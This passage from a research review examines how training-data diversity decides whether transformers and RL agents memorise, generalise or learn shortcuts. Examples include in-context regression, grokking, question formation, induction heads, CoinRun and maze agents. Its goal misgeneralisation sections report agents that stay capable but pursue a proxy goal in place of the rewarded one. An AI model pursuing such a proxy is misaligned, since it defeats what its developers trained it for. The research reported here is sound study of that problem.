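Suppose, using invented numbers, that memorising takes 100 bits per task and saves 0.01 bit on each example of that task. Memorising then saves bits overall only after 100/0.01 = 10,000 examples per task. If the saving per example shrinks as the number of tasks grows, memorising requires even more examples per task before it saves bits overall.

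| Number of tasks | Cost of memorising all of them | Saving per example | Break-even, examples per task | Break-even, examples in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10,000 bits | 0.01 bit | 10,000 | 1 million |
| 10,000 | 1 million bits | 0.01 bit | 10,000 | 100 million |
| 10,000 | 1 million bits | 0.002 bit | 50,000 | 500 million |

The illustration counts every saved bit in full. In the formula, evidence grows only as n<sup>1−α</sup>, more slowly than the amount of training, which delays the break-even point further. Setting η to zero gives the amount of training at which memorisation takes over:

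n* = [ln 2 · (C<sub>mem</sub><sup>β</sup> − C<sub>gen</sub><sup>β</sup>) / γ(L<sub>gen</sub> − L<sub>mem</sub>)]<sup>1/(1−α)</sup>

In the urn task, n* rose faster than in proportion to the number of tasks, as Wurgaft and colleagues had predicted.

The researchers tested the formula on 72 combinations of task, prompt length, dimension and layer width, with 11 training runs for each. For each combination, they fitted α, β and γ to the transformer's predictions at some of the checkpoints. On average, the formula explained 97% of the variance in the transformers' predictions for regression, while the rank correlation was 0.97 for the urns and the agreement was 0.92 for classification. The calculated weights also correlated at 0.98 or 0.99 with the transformers' measured position between the two predictors, even though the researchers had not fitted the formula to that measurement.

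The formula is very accurate for one with three constants, but it describes which solution appears without identifying what in the network produces it. The preference for simplicity is an assumption, and compressed file size is sometimes a poor measure of simplicity. In three of the classification setups, the two predictors were about equally complex by this measure, although the transformers clearly favoured memorising a few items. Wurgaft and colleagues multiplied the size of the general predictor's code by five to correct for this.

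The fitted exponent β fell as the layers became wider, so the penalty on complexity was weaker for larger models. The formula reproduces the effect of model size without assuming a hard limit on the model's capacity. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) arrives at a similar trade-off between loss and complexity, using a measure of complexity that depends on the architecture.

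Turnbull and Simon explain the early appearance of the general rule without assuming two competing solutions. The memorising predictor can be written as a sum of terms of increasing degree, and the low-degree terms alone come close to the general predictor. A model that learns those terms first will therefore pass near the general rule on its way to memorisation. Ridge regression, the general rule here, depends only on the average and spread of the tasks, whereas memorisation also depends on finer details such as their kurtosis. This would explain why removing the kurtosis kept a transformer near the general rule. Turnbull and Simon add that even the best truncation of the sum usually falls somewhat short of the general solution.

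### Two thresholds in one transformer

In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) found evidence that learning speed and capacity each set a threshold in the same network. They trained a two-layer transformer on Markov chains, random sequences in which the probability of the next state depends only on the current one. Each chain had ten states and its own table of transition probabilities. They drew M tables before training and generated every training sequence from one of them.

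A model can predict the next state from how often each state has occurred or, more accurately, from how often each state has followed the current one. It can generalise by using either kind of count directly, or memorise by using the counts to identify the chain and then recalling that chain's transition table. All the transformers began with the simplest of these four strategies, generalising from counts of single states. Those trained on few chains then turned to memorisation, while those trained on many switched abruptly to generalising from counts of consecutive pairs.

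Gibson and colleagues traced the circuits behind these strategies by replacing the signal along one connection at a time with its average and measuring how the predictions changed. The general strategy for pairs uses an induction head. The first attention layer adds a record of the previous state to each position. The second attention layer finds the positions whose record matches the current state and reads off the states there. In the sequence A C B A C D A, the current state is A and C followed it both times before, so the circuit predicts C without using any stored information about the chain.

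To memorise, the transformer uses a circuit that Gibson and colleagues call a task recognition head. The first layer encodes each pair of neighbouring states, and the second attention layer averages these codes into a task vector, which identifies the chain. The second MLP combines the task vector with the current state to produce the stored probabilities. When the researchers replaced a sequence's task vector with one from a different chain, the transformer predicted using that chain's probabilities.

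The lower threshold was about 94 chains. Below it, the transformer never developed the induction head, and near it the outcome depended on the random seed. Gibson and colleagues attribute this to a race between circuits. The circuit that predicts better early in training gets more influence over the output, and the other then learns more slowly, so a small early advantage can determine the outcome.

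They tested this by slowing the learning of the induction head, and the threshold roughly doubled. The architecture had not changed, so capacity cannot explain the shift. When they instead gave the second MLP the identity of the chain, which made memorising faster, the threshold rose about tenfold. This is a less clean test of speed, because the network no longer had to work out which chain it was seeing.

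Above 94 chains, the transformer learned the general solution first and later switched to memorisation. The delay before the switch grew with the number of chains, M, roughly in proportion to (7,000 − M)<sup>−2</sup>, so halving the distance to 7,000 quadrupled the delay. Gibson and colleagues infer that above about 7,000 chains the transformer would never switch to memorisation. Estimates based on the share of chains it memorised gave a similar limit, about 5,000. Both figures are extrapolations, since no experiment can run long enough to show that a network never memorises.

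The researchers attribute the upper threshold to capacity. In a simplified version of the memorising circuit, removing one hidden layer from the second MLP lowered the threshold by a factor of ten, whereas adding a layer to the encoder made little difference. Lengthening the task vector raised the threshold approximately exponentially. The circuit seems to be limited mainly by its ability to convert the task vector into the right probabilities, and less by its ability to distinguish the chains.

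The same stripped-down circuit could also generalise. When trained on many chains with a task vector of about 100 numbers, long enough to hold a full table, it learned to read the transition probabilities from the vector. It memorised when trained on few chains, even when the vector was long enough. Diversity can therefore change what a single circuit computes, as well as which of two circuits the model uses.

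The two thresholds help reconcile the earlier results. Nguyen and Reddy's threshold resembles the lower one, because it marks where the general solution first appears. The regression threshold is closer to the upper one, because it marks where more training starts to move the model towards the rule rather than away from it. This would explain why the regression threshold rose with capacity in the small transformer, but not why extra width had no effect in the main one.

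### Grokking and the critical dataset size

Earlier research on grokking studied a similar competition. In 2022, Power and colleagues reported that small networks trained on arithmetic could reach high training accuracy long before they did well on new examples. A standard task is modular addition, which works like adding hours on a 12-hour clock, where 9 + 5 = 2. Every sum is a different case, so a larger dataset is also more diverse. Unlike the regression experiments, these experiments therefore cannot separate diversity from volume.

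*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) derives a critical dataset size from two circuits that compete under weight decay. A circuit is more efficient if it produces equally confident answers with smaller weights. The memorising circuit needs larger weights as examples are added, while the general circuit does not. At the critical size, the two are about equally efficient. Well above it, weight decay favours the general circuit, and grokking occurs. The theory also predicts "ungrokking", in which a network that has learned the rule returns to memorising when it is trained further on a dataset below the critical size.

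*Critical Data Size of Language Models from a Grokking Perspective* (2024) reports a threshold of this kind in modular addition, below which the model only memorised. As the dataset grew beyond the threshold, the number of steps needed to generalise fell from 3,500 to 500, while the number needed to memorise hardly changed, so the delay between the two nearly vanished. More data helped here by speeding up learning of the general solution, whereas in Nguyen and Reddy's task it slowed down memorisation.

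In *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities* (2024), larger networks needed less data to generalise on modular addition. If models generalised because they ran out of room to memorise the data, one would expect larger networks to need more, which is what happened with the small regression transformer. Capacity may determine whether a network can store the data, but it has no consistent effect on how much data the network needs to learn the rule.

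More recent papers examine datasets larger than the critical size. *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (2026) treats each example as a constraint on the weights, so a larger dataset leaves fewer settings that fit. The remaining settings increasingly coincide with those that work on new data, and the delay before generalisation disappears. *Slower Generalization, Faster Memorization* (2026) suggests that generalisation does not keep getting faster as more data is added, but is fastest at an intermediate dataset size.

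In grokking, the model memorises first and learns the rule later, while the regression transformers trained on few tasks learned the rule first and memorised later. This difference makes sense if the order depends on how quickly each solution is learned, and the final outcome depends on each solution's loss and complexity. In modular addition, both solutions fit the training data, so weight decay can eventually favour the rule. In regression, memorisation has the lower loss, so longer training can favour memorisation. *An evolutionary perspective on modes of learning in Transformers* (2025) describes changes in both directions. On images of handwritten characters, a transformer first used the examples in the prompt and later relied on its weights. When the task was to predict points on a sine curve, it relied on its weights first and the prompt later.

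### Does the general solution last?

Researchers call a general solution "transient" if memorisation later replaces it. They agree that this happens at moderate diversity, but disagree about what happens at high diversity if training continues for long enough.

| Account | Expected result of much longer training |
|---|---|
| Raventós and colleagues | No return to memorisation above the diversity threshold |
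| Nguyen and Reddy | A return if regularisation weakens the copying circuit, otherwise none |
| Wurgaft and colleagues | A return that comes later with more tasks, and possibly never if the two predictors become almost identical |
| Gibson and colleagues | A return below the upper threshold, none above it |
| Turnbull and Simon | A return as the model fits the finer details of the training tasks |

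Nguyen and Reddy's condition arises because their two circuits learn from the same remaining error. Once the model can copy, little error is left, so the MLP memorises extremely slowly. Without regularisation, the copying circuit keeps getting stronger. If weight decay acts more strongly on the attention layer than on the MLP, copying weakens as the MLP memorises, and eventually disappears.

Raventós and colleagues saw no return above the threshold in their longest runs. They also compared their models' weights with those of a model trained on unlimited tasks. Models trained on many tasks lay in the same low-loss region as that model. Large barriers separated it from models trained on fewer than 2<sup>13</sup> tasks, meaning that a straight path between the two sets of weights passed through much higher losses. This suggests that the models trained on many tasks had found the same kind of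 solution as the one trained on unlimited tasks, but not that they would have kept it indefinitely.

Wurgaft and colleagues dispute the claim that such models only move closer to the general rule. In their own regression runs with 256 and 512 tasks, the transformers came closer to both the general and the memorising predictor over 100,000 steps, but approached the memorising one faster. Wurgaft and colleagues call this a refutation, and expect that the models would eventually turn away from the general rule. The runs show that getting closer to the general rule does not rule out growing memorisation. However, the transformers were still getting closer to the general rule when training ended, so the runs do not show them turning away from it.

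The learning rate, which sets how much the weights change at each step, complicates the comparison. Raventós and colleagues lowered it during the second half of training, which they name as a limitation because small steps late in a run could hide a slow return. But Wurgaft and colleagues found that transformers trained at a constant learning rate often levelled off before they had fully memorised, and that lowering the rate sometimes brought them closer to memorisation. This effect was fragile: in one regression setup, it appeared when they raised the rate to its peak over the first 500 steps, but not when they took 5,000.

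## Does diversity decide which rule is learned, or only that some rule is?

In the regression experiments, the only obvious alternative to memorising was the intended rule. But in many tasks, several general procedures fit the training data, and some are shortcuts. For example, if the larger digit always comes second in the training pairs, "output the second digit" fits them as well as "output the larger digit" does. It is also as general, because it gives an answer for every pair. More diversity could therefore move a model from memorisation to a shortcut.

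Qin and colleagues examined this possibility in the 2025 version of their study of question formation. They varied the number and kind of sentence structures in the training data separately, and the two had different effects.

### One statement, two questions

Qin and colleagues describe two rules for forming a question in this task. The linear rule moves the first auxiliary verb, and the hierarchical rule moves the auxiliary of the main clause.

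| Statement | Linear rule | Hierarchical rule |
|---|---|---|
| My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait. | Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait? | Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait? |
| My unicorn who doesn't sing does move. | Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move? | Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move? |

Only the hierarchical rule gives correct English, so the linear rule is a shortcut. The rules agree on the sentence about the unicorn and the dogs because its relative clause, "that do wait", comes at the end. Linguists call such sentences right-branching. In "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", the relative clause comes between the main clause's subject and its verb, which makes the sentence centre-embedded.

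Qin and colleagues kept centre-embedded sentences out of the question task during training, so the main auxiliary always came first and the hierarchical and linear rules both fitted every example. They then tested the models on questions where the two rules give different answers. A model scores 100% on these if it follows the hierarchical rule, 0% if it follows the linear rule and about 25% if it guesses.

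Centre-embedded sentences could still appear in a second task, which was to repeat a statement unchanged. Copying involves no choice of auxiliary, so a copied statement cannot contradict the linear rule for questions. A typical training set had 50,000 questions and 50,000 statements to copy, with a vocabulary of 72 words. For each version of the data, the researchers trained six-layer transformers from scratch with 50 different random seeds.

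### How copied statements affect the questions

When the training data contained no centre-embedded statements, none of the 50 models learned the hierarchical rule, whether they copied right-branching statements or had no copying task. When all the copied statements were centre-embedded, the models strongly favoured the hierarchical rule.

The copying task can influence the question task because a language model learns to predict every word of a sequence, including the statement. In a right-branching sentence, the verb is close to its subject, so a model can predict the verb's form from the word or two before it. In a centre-embedded sentence, a relative clause of varying length separates them, and the model has to keep track of two subject–verb pairs. Qin and colleagues argue that a model can track these pairs more efficiently by representing the sentence as a tree than by relying on word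 order. The models then apparently used the same representation to form questions.

They relate this to a debate about how children learn grammar. The linguist David Lightfoot argued in 1989 that simple examples of a grammatical rule can be enough if a child hears rich enough language elsewhere. Similarly, the sentences that steered the models towards the hierarchical rule were not questions.

In a second experiment, models put past-tense sentences into the present. Given "My zebra behind the peacocks smiled", a model following the linear rule makes the verb agree with the nearest noun and writes "smile", while one following the hierarchical rule makes it agree with the subject, "zebra", and writes "smiles". Here the training examples could be centre-embedded, as long as both nouns were singular or both were plural. Qin and colleagues raised the share of centre-embedded sentences while keeping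 the total number of examples fixed. At 5%, most models did worse than chance on right-branching test sentences. By 50%, most had learned the hierarchical rule for both kinds of sentence.

### Three outcomes as the number of structures grows

To study diversity separately, Qin and colleagues made all 50,000 copied statements centre-embedded and varied only the number of distinct syntax trees, or sentence structures, among them.

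With fewer than five trees, training was stable but the models learned neither rule in general. Models that had copied statements of only one structure applied the hierarchical rule to questions with that structure or a similar one. Their accuracy fell as test sentences became less similar to that structure, down to the 25% expected from guessing. They had memorised a structure and could fill it with new words, much as the regression transformers memorised tasks and applied them to new prompts.

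With 5 to 20 trees, training became unstable. Accuracy on ordinary questions stayed high, but accuracy on questions where the rules differ could swing widely between checkpoints. Qin and colleagues measured this instability by testing each model every 2,000 steps and averaging the size of the change in accuracy from one test to the next. A run that alternated between 20% and 80% would have an instability of 0.6.

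With 50 trees or more, the models reliably learned the hierarchical rule. They had already begun to shift to a general solution at five trees, where accuracy no longer depended on how closely a test sentence resembled the copied ones. These counts can't be compared directly with the 2<sup>14</sup> tasks of the regression experiment, because trees and regression tasks are different units, and each tree here stood for a very large number of sentences.

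### Firm commitment to the wrong rule

Qin and colleagues then repeated the experiment with data that favoured the linear rule. They made 99% of the copied statements right-branching and 1% centre-embedded, and varied the number of trees within the 1%. The same three outcomes appeared. With few trees, the models memorised structures. With more, training became unstable. With many, the models settled firmly on the linear rule and got nearly all the test questions wrong.

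| Statements to copy | Result on questions where the rules differ |
|---|---|
| All centre-embedded, fewer than 5 trees | Hierarchical rule on familiar structures, guessing on distant ones |
| All centre-embedded, 50 trees or more | Hierarchical rule |
| 90% centre-embedded, 10% right-branching | Stable runs split between the two rules |
| 1% centre-embedded with many trees, 99% right-branching | Linear rule |
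| All right-branching | Neither rule, about 25% correct |

Qin and colleagues conclude that diversity determines whether a model commits to a general rule, while the kind of sentence that dominates the data determines which rule it is. They measure commitment regardless of which rule is learned, by counting the runs that end above 95% or below 5% accuracy, so a model that is consistently wrong counts as committed.

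The experiment with mostly right-branching data is weaker evidence than the one with centre-embedded data. Right-branching statements have little structural variety, so all the added diversity was in about 500 centre-embedded statements. It is odd that these helped models follow the linear rule, since centre-embedded statements favour the hierarchical rule when they are in the majority. Possibly, models that had never seen a centre-embedded clause were unable to process the test questions, which all contain one. A few hundred varied examples may have fixed that without changing how the models chose the auxiliary. If so, the experiment shows that diversity can make a model apply a shortcut more widely, but it doesn't show that variety among right-branching sentences would have the same effect.

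The kind of sentence in the training data does not fully determine which rule a model learns, because the random seed also matters. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained 80 models on each mixture for twice as many steps. The mixture changed how likely models were to learn each rule, but some learned the linear rule even when all the copied statements were centre-embedded. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this training set may not have been diverse enough. If they are right, more diversity would change which rule those models learn, as well as whether they learn one.

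*Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* (2024) compares grammars by how well they fit a dataset and how simple they are. A grammar of nested phrases beat a linear grammar both on a dataset with few sentence types and on one with many. On the less diverse dataset, a very simple grammar with no phrases beat them both. On the more diverse dataset, the grammar of nested phrases was the best overall, and transformers trained on that dataset generalised hierarchically. Greater diversity therefore favoured a more complex grammar, but it did not change whether the nested or the linear grammar was better. Qin and colleagues object that this comparison explains neither why models often learn the linear rule before the hierarchical one nor why results differ across random seeds.

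### A shortcut that varied distances can remove

Diversity can remove a shortcut in other settings. Kawata, Song and colleagues (2025), in *From Shortcut to Induction Head*, proved this for a task in which a special token, the trigger, appears twice. When it appears again, the model has to output the token that followed it the first time. Suppose the trigger is t and the model reads

p q r t K s u v t

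The correct output is K. A model can find it with an induction head, the copying circuit that also appeared in the Markov chain experiments, by locating the earlier t and copying the token after it. In every training sequence, however, the stretches of filler before the first and second triggers are equally long. If each has ℓ tokens, the second trigger is at position T = 2ℓ + 3 and the answer is at position ℓ + 2, which equals (T + 1)/2. Here ℓ is 3, so the trigger is at position 9 and the answer is at position 5. A model can therefore get every training sequence right by copying the token at position (T + 1)/2, without locating the earlier t.

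The positional shortcut fails if the two stretches differ in length, as in

p t K q r s u v t

The induction head still gives K, but the token at position 5 is now r.

Kawata and colleagues varied the length ℓ from one training sequence to another. Their measure of diversity, the max-sum ratio, is

R = max<sub>ℓ</sub>(q<sub>ℓ</sub>/ℓ) / Σ<sub>ℓ</sub>(q<sub>ℓ</sub>/ℓ)

where q<sub>ℓ</sub> is the share of training sequences with filler length ℓ. The ratio is 1 if all sequences have the same length, and it falls as the lengths become more varied. For lengths 3 to 8 in equal shares, the shares cancel and

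R = (1/3) / (1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5 + 1/6 + 1/7 + 1/8) = 0.27

| Filler lengths, in equal shares | Max-sum ratio |
|---|---|
| 3 only | 1.00 |
| 3 to 8 | 0.27 |
| 8 to 13 | 0.21 |

They proved that if R is below a certain threshold, a one-layer transformer learns to copy correctly for any two lengths that fit within the maximum sequence length. If R is above another threshold of the same order, the model fails on some sequences with unequal stretches. Both thresholds are proportional to 1/n, where n is the number of tokens that can serve as the trigger.

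The proof follows what the model learns in its first training steps. Each length ℓ strengthens its own positional link. Sequences with ℓ = 3 strengthen a link from position 9 to position 5, and sequences with ℓ = 4 strengthen one from position 11 to position 6. Sequences of every length also strengthen the same copying link, which runs from the trigger to any token that comes right after an earlier trigger. Varying the length therefore divides the positional signal among many weak links but leaves the copying signal intact. The max-sum ratio is roughly the strength of the strongest positional link divided by that of the copying link. The formula divides by ℓ because an untrained model spreads its attention evenly over the sequence, so a longer sequence strengthens each link less.

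Greater diversity again leads to the rule without any training example that rules out the positional shortcut. The shortcut would give perfect training accuracy however varied the sequence lengths are, but the model learns the copying circuit more strongly when the lengths vary more.

### What longer sequences cost

Short sequences have the most weight in the max-sum ratio R, so adding longer sequences lowers R slowly when the training set includes very short ones. Suppose there are ten possible triggers, R has to fall to 1/10, and all filler lengths in the set are equally common. If the lengths start at 1, the training data must include every length up to 12,367. If they start at 10, the lengths from 10 to 26 are enough. Raising the minimum length is therefore far more effective than widening the range, but each sequence then takes more compute to process.

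Kawata and colleagues calculated which mixture of lengths minimises the average compute per sequence, assuming that compute grows with the square of sequence length. In that mixture, lengths run from 1 to n, and each length's share is proportional to the length. For three triggers, lengths 1, 2 and 3 have shares of 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2, so the average squared length is 6. A mixture with equal shares of every length from 1 upwards would have to include lengths up to 11, which raises that average to 46. The calculation doesn't account for how many sequences the model needs, so a different mixture might require the least compute overall.

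The theorem covers a very simplified model with one layer, which is trained with a single large step on each of its two weight matrices and receives the previous token as part of its input. In experiments with this model, accuracy on sequences with unequal stretches tended to rise as Kawata and colleagues extended the range of lengths, and more triggers required a wider range. In many of its errors, the model output the token at the midpoint, as the theory predicts.

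They also trained an ordinary three-layer transformer with a standard optimiser, and it showed the same trend, though the transition was less sharp. But they stopped each run once accuracy on ordinary sequences exceeded 90%, so the experiment does not show whether the copying circuit would last through longer training.

### Which features have to vary

The grammar and copying results are consistent if diversity weakens a shortcut only when the model must learn something extra for each new case. The positional shortcut in copying needs a separate link for every length, so varied lengths weaken it. In the grammar task, "move the first auxiliary" is a single instruction that gives the right answer for any words and any right-branching structure, so adding more of either makes it no more complex. The same is true of "output the second digit", which is no harder to learn from 45 ascending pairs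 than from ten.

This may also explain why a larger vocabulary helped Li and Webb's models learn patterns such as ABA. The models' shortcut needed a separate association for every token, while the rule of comparing tokens stayed the same. In both experiments, the data varied in the feature that the shortcut used, which was token identity in Li and Webb's experiment and position in the other.

Varying a feature that the rule uses can have the opposite effect. In the trigger task, using more distinct trigger tokens makes the dataset more diverse by most measures. But the copying circuit needs a link for each trigger, so its signal is divided among them, while the positional links stay as strong as before. This makes the model more likely to learn the shortcut. A developer who adds variety without knowing which procedure it makes harder to learn could make the outcome worse.

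Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo (2026), in *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally*, make a related point about grammar. They count the ways a dataset builds a given type of phrase. "A cat" and "the mice" count as one way of building a noun phrase, and "a cat on a mat" and "mice in the attic" as another. The COGS test requires models to translate sentences into logical formulas. In its training data, phrases such as "the cake on the plate" appear only as objects, but its test data includes sentences such as "The pizza in the oven burned", where such a phrase is the subject. Small transformers had usually failed on these sentences, although they could use a familiar noun in a new position.

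Many researchers took this as a weakness of transformers. Moisio and colleagues suspected the training data was the cause, because it contained many nouns but few kinds of noun phrase. When they added other kinds of noun phrase to the training set, the models did better on the test. They also made more than a hundred variants of a simpler artificial dataset, and found that this kind of diversity helped about equally with new uses of words and new uses of structures. Counting distinct sentences doesn't measure this diversity, because a dataset can gain thousands of sentences from new nouns without gaining a new kind of phrase.

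Even variation in the right feature has diminishing returns. *Distance generalization in transformers* (2026) reports that training on a wider range of distances improved performance beyond that range, but less than proportionally. Models without explicit position encoding did better than models with it, which is consistent with positional shortcuts being part of the problem.

The argument about separate links also depends on how the model encodes position. Kawata and colleagues gave each position its own independent code, so nothing learned about positions 9 and 5 carried over to positions 11 and 6. A model that could calculate the midpoint in one operation would have a positional shortcut that works for every length, so varying the lengths might do little to weaken it. The researchers leave other position encodings to future work.

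### How far the small models can be trusted

Different models can learn different rules from the same data. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of parentheses. A model could fit the million training examples by checking either that there were as many closing parentheses as opening ones or that the parentheses were properly nested. The two rules give different answers for a string such as ")(", which has one of each in the wrong order.

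All the models classified ordinary test strings almost perfectly. Strings on which the rules give different answers showed that one-layer models never learned nesting, and that two-layer models learned it more often than three-layer models did. Weight decay made two-layer models more likely to learn nesting and the others more likely to learn counting. Some one-layer models without weight decay followed neither rule and classified the unfamiliar strings by their first symbol. Li and colleagues conclude that the simplest rule depends on the model's settings, so no dataset favours the same rule in every network.

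Depth also mattered for question formation. When 90% of the copied statements were centre-embedded, Zhao and colleagues found that most three-layer models scored around 70% and followed neither rule consistently. Most six-layer models scored 100% but some scored 0%, so the deeper models applied a rule more consistently, though sometimes the wrong one.

Qin and colleagues' models began to commit reliably to a rule between 20 and 50 trees, but that range comes from one architecture and one artificial grammar with 72 words. The researchers caution that their findings may not hold for larger models or for models that learn many tasks at once. Earlier studies they cite found that transformers pretrained on Wikipedia or on speech to children learned the hierarchical rule when fine-tuned on question formation. Natural text contains both centre-embedded sentences and a great variety of structures,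 so those studies cannot show which was responsible.

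## How many examples that contradict a shortcut are needed to remove it?

Suppose a shortcut gives the right answer on 98% of 10,000 training examples. The other 200 are disambiguating examples, and a model that relies on the shortcut gets them wrong. It can remove these errors either by learning the rule or by keeping the shortcut and memorising 200 exceptions, as with the patched shortcut for the digit pairs.

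Counting bits gives a rough idea of how much information a model must store to memorize the exceptions. If there are only two possible answers, the model only has to store which examples are exceptions, because the right answer for those is the opposite of the shortcut's. Picking out 200 exceptions from 10,000 examples takes about 1,400 bits, or 7 bits per exception.

| Training examples | Share that contradict the shortcut | Exceptions | Bits needed to pick them out |
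|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.2% | 20 | 200 |
| 10,000 | 2% | 200 | 1,400 |
| 100,000 | 2% | 2,000 | 14,000 |

Suppose the rule takes 1,000 more bits to express than the shortcut. Encoding 200 exceptions to the shortcut would take more than those 1,000 bits, but encoding 20 would take fewer. The number of exceptions therefore matters as well as their share. With ten times as much data from the same source, the exceptions take ten times as many bits to encode, while the rule takes the same number as before.

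The calculation assumes that the exceptions have nothing in common. If they are 200 copies of one example, the model has to store only one. If the shortcut is "grass means cow" and all 200 exceptions come from the same beach, the model can add a single condition about sand. When exceptions are few or similar, the model is therefore more likely to keep the shortcut and add special cases than to learn the rule. It may also leave the errors uncorrected, since errors on 2% of the examples may add too little to the average loss to be corrected before training ends.

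### Two million levels with the coin in the same place

Some of the clearest experiments on this question use CoinRun, a platform video game that Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues introduced in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). A program generates each level from a random seed. The agent starts at the far left, and a single coin lies at the far right. Hitting any obstacle in between kills the agent, and only the coin gives a reward.

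Cobbe and colleagues tested how many levels an agent must train on before it can play new ones. They trained each agent for 256 million time steps, most on a fixed set of 100 to 16,000 levels and one on an unlimited supply. Agents trained on fewer than 4,000 levels did much worse on new levels than on familiar ones, and a gap was still noticeable at 16,000. The agent with an unlimited supply saw about two million levels and did best.

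These results concern memorisation. They cannot show whether the agents learned to collect the coin or to run to the right, because both lead to the same place in every training and test level.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on 100,000 ordinary levels and tested them on levels with the coin in a random place. The agents still avoided the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that an agent remains capable in a new situation but pursues a different goal from the one rewarded in training. They point out that it requires a varied training environment, because an agent trained on only a few levels tends to memorise sequences of actions and does nothing sensible in a new level. The variety of levels taught these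 agents a general skill at avoiding obstacles, which they used to follow the shortcut of running to the end.

### Moving the coin in 2% of levels

Langosco and colleagues then trained more agents with the coin placed randomly in some of the levels. With 2% of levels changed this way, the agents missed the coin far less often at test time, and larger shares helped more. If this experiment used their standard 100,000 levels, 2% is about 2,000 levels.

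Fewer than 2,000 of these levels may have contradicted the shortcut, because an agent that runs to the right often collects the coin by accident. In *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up study, a baseline agent collected the moved coin in 55.5% of levels. An agent with standard training collected it in 59.1%, but it did not seek the coin out and would run straight past it. If the baseline's 44.5% miss rate carries over, only about 900 of the 2,000 levels contradicted the shortcut.

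This is a small number for such a large effect, but the conditions were favourable. The coin is visible on the screen, so "go to the coin" is a fairly simple rule, and the levels with randomly placed coins share no obvious property that would let the agent learn an exception for them. The agents also learned the game from scratch, whereas language models start reinforcement learning with a strong prior from pretraining.

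In another game, a mouse searches a maze for cheese. An agent trained with the cheese always in the top right corner went there even when the cheese was elsewhere. Langosco and colleagues then placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner, using a larger region in each training run. As the region grew, agents did better on mazes with the cheese anywhere, but they still relied on location until the region was quite large. Many of these training mazes contradicted "go to the corner", but in similar ways, so an agent could still do well by heading for the top right and looking for the cheese from there.

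Exceptions that cover only part of the range of positions are sometimes enough. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the CoinRun experiment with coins spread evenly over the rightmost 20% of each level, and the agent learned to collect coins anywhere. An agent that runs past the coin to the end of the level gets no reward, which may be why a narrower range was enough in this game.

With random placement, researchers also don't need to know exactly what the shortcut is. CoinRun agents have an actor, which chooses the actions, and a critic, which estimates future reward. Langosco and colleagues found that the two had learned different shortcuts from the same levels. The critic gave its highest estimates next to the wall at the end of the level, whether or not a coin was there. But when the researchers made that wall permeable, the actor ran through it and kept going right in all 114 trials.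 A level with the coin in the middle, away from any wall, would contradict both "move right" and "go to the wall", while one with the coin beside a wall halfway along would contradict only "move right".

But random placement removes only shortcuts based on position. In a second version of the maze, the reward was a yellow line in a random place. When the researchers then offered the agent a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, it went to the gem 89% of the time. The reward in training had always been both yellow and a line, so varying its position could not show the agent whether colour or shape mattered.

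### Training on the levels where the agent fails

Later research on goal misgeneralisation has asked what to do when the disambiguating levels are very rare. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, describe the problem in terms of the share of such levels in training, α, and the amount by which training falls short of the best possible average reward, ε. With rewards between 0 and 1, they prove that if

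α ≤ ε

then some policy can follow the shortcut everywhere and still count as a successful result of training. An agent that always goes to the corner, and gets nothing in the 2% of mazes where the cheese is elsewhere, is at most 0.02 short of the best average. If training typically ends 0.03 short, the average reward gives no reason to reject this agent.

The theorem shows only that training can produce such an agent. The policy that training finds also depends on the prior, which Abdel Sadek and colleagues leave out of their analysis. The CoinRun agents mostly learned to collect the coin when 2% of the training levels were random, even though an agent that sometimes dies on the way could easily fall more than 0.02 short of the optimum.

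Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose changing how often each level appears during training. An agent's regret on a level is how much less reward it gets than the best possible policy would. In minimax regret training, an adversary chooses the levels with the highest regret, and the agent trains on those. If the agent always goes to the corner, its regret is highest in mazes with the cheese elsewhere, so the adversary keeps choosing those mazes until the agent looks for the cheese. They prove that a policy within ε of the optimum for this objective falls at most ε short of the best possible reward on any mixture of the available levels, however rare the levels that distinguish the goal from the shortcut were at first.

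The guarantee assumes a perfect adversary, although a slightly weaker version holds for an approximate one. In experiments with small grid mazes, ordinary training on random levels produced agents that pursued the wrong goal. Existing regret-based methods were more robust but did not always succeed.

The adversary needs no information about the shortcut, but the available levels must include some that contradict it. The reward must also be correct on those levels, although the 2023 CoinRun study suggests that this is not always necessary. It reports that an agent using a method named ACE learned to go for the coin after further training on levels with moved coins, without any information about rewards there.

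The order of training can matter too. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained agents in two stages to reach objects with particular colours and shapes. Agents valued a new feature much less if the second stage paired it with a feature that the first stage had already rewarded. For example, an agent that has learned to go to crosses may learn little about red from a second stage that rewards red crosses. A shortcut learned early could block later learning in the same way. Agents trained on a greater variety of features also pursued more goals, rather than settling on one.

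### One environment more than the number of misleading features

A hospital cannot choose at random which patients have pneumonia, the way a game designer can put a coin anywhere. Developers can instead collect data in several environments, such as different hospitals, where the shortcut works to different degrees. *Invariant risk minimisation* (IRM), which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, is meant to use these differences by looking for a representation of the input on which the same classifier is the best possible one in every training environment. If a feature's connection to the label changes between hospitals, the best classifier changes too, so IRM should reject that feature.

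Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, worked out how many environments are needed to remove a shortcut. In their model, the label y is +1 or −1. The general rule uses only the features that have the same relation to the label in every environment. The other features are spurious. In environment e, they are normally distributed around a mean of y·μ<sub>e</sub>, and μ<sub>e</sub> differs between environments.

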